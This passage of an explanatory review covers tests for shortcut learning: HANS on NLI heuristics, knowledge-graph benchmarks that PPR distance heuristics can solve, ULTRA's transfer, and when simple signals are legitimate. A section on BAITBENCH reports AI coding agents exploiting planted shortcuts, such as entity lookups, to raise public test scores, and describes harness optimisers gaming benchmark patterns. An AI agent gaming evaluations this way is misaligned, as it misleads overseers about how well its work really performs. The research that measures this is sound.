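One test that needs no new data compares a model's accuracy on the queries that the heuristic solves with its accuracy on those it fails. If the best model on FB v1 solved 95% of the queries that PPR solves, it would have to solve about 37% of the others to average 60.7%. If its success had nothing to do with PPR's, it would solve about 60.7% of each group. The test's weakness is that queries with nearby answers may be easier for other reasons, such as more known facts about the entities involved. Gururangan and colleagues' comparison of easy and hard SNLI items, described above, has the same limitation.

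A tester can change only the shortcut feature, without changing the right answer. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test. It also describes sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that changes the right answer. A model that uses a shortcut may change its answer in an invariance test and keep it in a sensitivity test. Betz and colleagues ran an invariance test when they gave right answers a false extra hypernym. Their control was an extra triple with a different relation. Such a control is important because any edit can disturb a model by making the input unusual.

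A tester can build or collect cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that depends on the shortcut should score below chance on them. Harder cases could also lower accuracy moderately, but they are less likely to push it below chance.

### HANS: sentence pairs on which the heuristics fail

The best-known test of the third kind is HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MultiNLI relied on three heuristics for deciding whether one sentence implies another. They wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50%, because HANS has only two labels.

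| Heuristic: a sentence implies… | Example on which it fails | Accuracy where it is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| Any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

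BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was 84%. Three older models scored between 1% and 11% on the pairs where the heuristics fail. BERT's averages also don't show how much its accuracy varied between templates. It was right on 39% of the misleading pairs when the first sentence joined two people with "and", but on none when the second sentence swapped subject and object.

The pairs on which the heuristics succeed serve as a control. If HANS were just difficult or unnatural, accuracy should fall on both halves, as it did for people. Paid online workers scored 75% on pairs where the right answer was "implies" and 77% where it was "doesn't imply", and three linguists averaged 97% overall. The models' errors were almost all in one direction, as the heuristics predict.

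This is strong evidence about how BERT handled such pairs, but it doesn't show how much of its 84% score on MultiNLI came from the heuristics. The second sentence used only words from the first in 2,419 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training examples (about 0.6%). The first sentence did imply the second in 2,158 of those, so the heuristic was usually right when it applied. If the test set is similar, the strict heuristic applies to very few of its items. A looser version, such as choosing "implies" when most words match, could matter more, but HANS doesn't measure that.

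McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the training data caused BERT's errors. They added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%, and trained BERT again. Its accuracy on HANS rose to 100% after rounding, and its MultiNLI score stayed about the same. Part of the gain on HANS could have come from memorising the templates. On a different dataset, accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short comparisons, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT could therefore learn to reject many such pairs, but the original training data had done little to teach it this.

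### Shortcuts that researchers planted on purpose

A tester has to guess which shortcuts exist in an ordinary benchmark. In two projects from 2026, researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew exactly what to remove.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave AI coding agents small prediction tasks and told them to get the best score on a public test set. In one task, each example belongs to an entity, such as a user, and has a numerical target:

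target = learnable signal + entity offset + noise.

The signal can be calculated from 50 features. The offset is a random number shared by all of an entity's examples, and the features contain no information about it. Because the same entities appear in the training and public test sets, a program can predict an entity's test targets by averaging its training targets. A hidden test set contains only new entities, which have no training targets to average.

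Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 and the noise 0.5. A program that has learned the signal perfectly will have a typical error of √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.06, on both test sets. A lookup with many examples per entity can reduce the public error to about 0.5, but its hidden error will be at least about 2.06. The difference between a program's public and hidden errors therefore shows whether it used the shortcut.

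A second task had near-copies of test examples planted in its training data. In a third, the labels were coin flips, so no method could do better than 50% without a shortcut. Across seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. The rate was 82.5% for the entity task and 16.3% for the coin flips. In the two numerical tasks, the median rise in error from the public to the hidden set was 1.005 for runs judged to be exploiting a shortcut and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. They also had each agent's submitted program, and reading a program can show directly whether it contains a lookup, which reading a neural network's parameters can't.

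In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the shortcut feature in their study of harnesses, the prompts, memory and tool rules that turn a language model into an agent. Automated methods now improve harnesses by repeatedly editing them and checking the benchmark score. The edits can exploit patterns that run through the whole benchmark, and testing on held-out questions won't reveal this. In one collection of US Treasury documents, for example, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit, such as "in thousands of dollars", come directly before a table. A harness that always looks for the unit just before the table will do well on new questions from the same collection.

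To measure such effects, Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks with planted shortcuts, and a second version with the same tasks and answers but without those shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 208 tasks that no method had used for optimisation. Their own method, CHASE, searches for changes in presentation that would remove a harness's gains, and rejects harnesses whose gains depend on presentation.

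| Harness | With shortcuts | Without shortcuts | Gain over start, with | Gain over start, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.9 | 15.2 | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6 | 18.3 | +11.7 | +3.0 |
| CHASE | 87.2 | 38.3 | +5.3 | +23.1 |
| Optimised on the version without shortcuts | 83.0 | 32.7 | +1.1 | +17.5 |

HarnessEvolve's accuracy fell by 75 points, but the starting harness's accuracy also fell by 67, so most of the drop doesn't come from the optimisation. The gain over the starting harness is the fairer measure. HarnessEvolve's gain shrank by 8.7 points (95% interval 2.4 to 14.9) to 3.0 points, which could be due to chance. CHASE's larger gain shows that improvement was possible without the shortcuts.

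Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison on a real coding benchmark, changing the formatting of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points and CHASE's from 11.4 to 10.5. This result is less certain because the test had only 21 tasks and CHASE had already used that change to select its harness.

### Trained models on the old and new graph benchmarks

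Nobody planted the distance shortcut in knowledge-graph benchmarks deliberately, and no version exists that removes it and leaves everything else unchanged. The nearest substitute is the set of partitioned graphs that Shomer and colleagues built to weaken it. They compared five trained models and PPR on the old and new benchmarks from two parent datasets. The table gives average Hits@10 in per cent and the relative change:

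| Method | WN18RR, old | WN18RR, new | Change | FB15k-237, old | FB15k-237, new | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 66.0 | 45.1 | −32% | 21.4 | 10.8 | −50% |
| Neural LP | 67.6 | 26.4 | −61% | 16.2 | 20.0 | +23% |
| NodePiece | 29.8 | 17.2 | −42% | 5.0 | 3.9 | −23% |
| InGram | 49.9 | 23.0 | −54% | 29.6 | 22.0 | −26% |
| RED-GNN | 70.6 | 50.3 | −29% | 25.0 | 27.5 | +10% |
| NBFNet | 72.2 | 52.5 | −27% | 24.8 | 26.9 | +8% |

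(The paper's own comparison lists 46.2% for PPR on the new WN18RR graphs, which is its score on the parent dataset. Its scores on the two new graphs average 45.1%.)

Shomer and colleagues report that performance fell by an average of 40.6% on WN18RR and 9.5% on FB15k-237, and conclude that removing the shortcut greatly reduces performance. But both averages include PPR, the heuristic the new graphs were designed to defeat. Without PPR, the average fall on FB15k-237 is about 1.5%, and three of the five trained models improved.

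On WN18RR, every model did worse, which fits the idea that the shortcut had inflated their scores. The results for the two new graphs complicate this:

| Method | Old graphs, average | First new graph | Second new graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 66.0 | 66.2 | 24.0 |
| NBFNet | 72.2 | 75.5 | 29.4 |
| RED-GNN | 70.6 | 72.9 | 27.7 |
| NodePiece | 29.8 | 29.6 | 4.8 |
| InGram | 49.9 | 38.0 | 8.0 |
| Neural LP | 67.6 | 37.9 | 14.8 |

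On the first new graph, PPR works as well as it did before, so the shortcut is still there. But Neural LP lost 30 points on that graph and InGram lost 12, and these losses must have a cause other than the removal of the shortcut. NBFNet and RED-GNN lost nothing there, so their entire decline comes from the second graph.

The second graph has a much smaller distance gap, but it also seems to contain a different mix of relations. Popularity ranking reaches a Hits@10 of 21.1% on this graph, compared with 2.8% on the first. If fewer of its test triples have a reverse among the known facts, for instance, the graph would be harder for both PPR and the trained models. The scores of PPR and the best trained model also rise and fall together across the four old WN versions. This would be expected if the models used distance, but also if both scores depended on how many right answers link directly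 to the query entity.

The FB15k-237 results are evidence against a large effect of distance on NBFNet and RED-GNN. If much of their old scores had come from the shortcut, their scores should have dropped when PPR's score halved. However, the new graphs may be easier in other ways, which could have hidden a loss caused by weaker distance signals. They have about 20 known facts per entity, while the old ones have between two and five. The old set also includes a graph in which every relation is new, whereas 27% and 63% of the relations are new in the two new graphs. Having more familiar relations should help NBFNet and RED-GNN, which assume them.

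The increases are also small. RED-GNN's average rose by 2.5 points, while its reported spread on the two new graphs is ±5.8 and ±4.2 points. The comparison therefore shows that PPR became weaker, but not how much any trained model had relied on distance.

### When a simple signal is legitimate

Even proof that a model uses a signal wouldn't settle whether it should. Shomer and colleagues object that PPR ignores relations and has no basis in the literature as a method for completing knowledge graphs. Their objection is a good reason to doubt that PPR measures relational reasoning, but it doesn't make nearness a bad predictor, since related things tend to be close together in a graph of facts.

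Language researchers have argued about the same question. Gardner and colleagues take the strict view, described above, that any link between a single word and a label is an artifact in a test of understanding. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these links differ. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the verdict unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" can reverse it. It's also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

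Eisenstein works this out in a toy model where half of all reviews are about pizza, half are about sushi, and half of all reviews are positive. A number α controls how strongly topic and verdict go together:

share of pizza reviews that are positive = (1 + α) / 2.

With α = 0.4, 70% of pizza reviews and 30% of sushi reviews are positive. In a city with different tastes, α could be −0.4, and a classifier that had learned to treat "pizza" as a sign of a positive review would be wrong more often than right. Balancing the data so that α is zero removes this cue without any loss.

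Balancing the adjectives is much less natural. Suppose 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones contain no negation. Positive adjectives then appear in 90% of positive reviews and in 20% of negative ones, as in "wasn't delicious". A review with a positive adjective is positive with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. To make every word uninformative by itself, half of the reviews of each kind would need a negation, so that "wasn't disappointing" was as common as "was delicious", which is very unlike real language. Even in such balanced data, swapping the adjective would reverse the verdict, so a word can matter without predicting anything by itself.

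Eisenstein treats a link between a word and a label as necessary for a harmful shortcut, but not sufficient. Somebody who knows the subject must also judge whether the word affects the right answer and whether the link will hold elsewhere. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that language tasks have more features that the right label partly depends on than purely irrelevant ones. Treating every link between a word and a label as a harmful shortcut still suits a benchmark for understanding negation, which should include many phrases like "wasn't delicious" even if real reviews contain few.

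Popularity in a knowledge graph falls between "pizza" and "amazing". The number of other actors in a graph has no effect on whether Anna is an actor. But popularity ranking is recomputed for each graph, so it adapts when the frequencies change, unlike a fixed belief about pizza. Its usefulness depends on whether the benchmark's frequencies resemble those in real use. A company filling gaps in a graph like FB15k-237 could reasonably use the signal, but it would overestimate the benefit if it relied on results from FB v3, where actors are far more common. The value of nearness also varies between graphs. Even before any cutting, PPR does well on WN18RR and badly on FB15k-237.

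Whether a shortcut is a problem also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Looking up an entity's past values is a mistake in BAITBENCH because the hidden test contains only new entities, but a shop predicting what its regular customers will spend should look up their past spending. Likewise, using popularity to predict missing facts can be sound, but it is not evidence of relational reasoning.

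### Whether ULTRA transfers relational knowledge

The dispute about ULTRA depends on this distinction. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* presents it as a model that learns how relations interact in some graphs and applies this to graphs with entirely different relations. Its MRR averaged 39.5% on graphs it had not trained on, compared with 34.4% for the best published models trained on each graph.

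ULTRA first builds a graph whose nodes are relations. It links two relations if they share an entity, and records whether the entity is the head or tail of each, which gives four kinds of link. For example, "authored" leads from a person to a book, and "genre" leads from a book to a genre. The book is the tail of "authored" and the head of "genre", so the two have a tail-to-head link. In a music graph, "composed" and "style" would likewise have a tail-to-head link. One neural network uses these links to describe every relation by its position relative to the query relation. A second network uses the descriptions to pass information through the original graph, starting from the query entity.

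Meilicke and colleagues argue that the published results aren't enough evidence that relational knowledge transfers, since their one-step baseline does about as well. The simplest explanation they offer is that ULTRA and the baseline both exploit the uneven frequencies in the inference graph. They don't show that ULTRA does this, and they mention differences that could explain why each wins on some benchmarks, such as that ULTRA combines evidence from many links while the baseline uses only its best rule.

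ULTRA's scores are still some evidence of transfer. Its parameters are fixed before it reaches a new graph, so it must have learned the procedure it applies there from other graphs, whereas people wrote the baseline's four rule patterns by hand. Even if ULTRA only counts common answers and follows direct links, it learned to do this and can apply it to graphs with unfamiliar relations. That would be a transfer of method, but much less than the multi-step relational reasoning that the benchmarks are supposed to test.

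Results on the new graphs of Shomer and colleagues rule out distance as the main explanation for at least some datasets. On the first graph from FB15k-237, a version of ULTRA not trained on that dataset had a Hits@10 of 69.6%, while PPR scored 9.1%, so ULTRA succeeded where PPR failed on at least 60.5% of all queries. The one-step baseline scored 64.4%, so ULTRA is only guaranteed to have succeeded where the baseline failed on 5.2% of all queries.

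The best evidence for ULTRA comes from Hetionet, the biomedical graph. ULTRA had not trained on it but scored 69.1% and 86.3% on the two new graphs, about the same as the best models trained for the task and far above PPR. We don't know how much simple frequencies contribute to these scores, because the one-step baseline's published results don't cover these graphs.

Pradel also tested models outside the usual benchmarks, on relational databases. A database links its tables through foreign keys, such as a column in a table of race results that identifies the driver. Pradel hid some of these links and had models rank the possible targets without seeing any names or other values. In a Formula 1 database, a network trained on three knowledge graphs put the right driver or team in the top ten for 78% to 100% of queries, while an untrained copy scored zero. Pradel's single-graph network also scored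 zero on these queries, though it nearly matched ULTRA on the knowledge-graph benchmarks.

The standard version of ULTRA, trained on three graphs, beat ranking by number of links on at most one of the 24 foreign keys in two databases. A version trained on more graphs beat it on ten. These databases may differ too much from ordinary knowledge graphs to be a fair test of what ULTRA was built for, and Pradel describes the experiment as preliminary. But it shows that a model can learn something general enough to work on a different kind of data, and that similar averages on the existing benchmarks don't predict which models have learned it.
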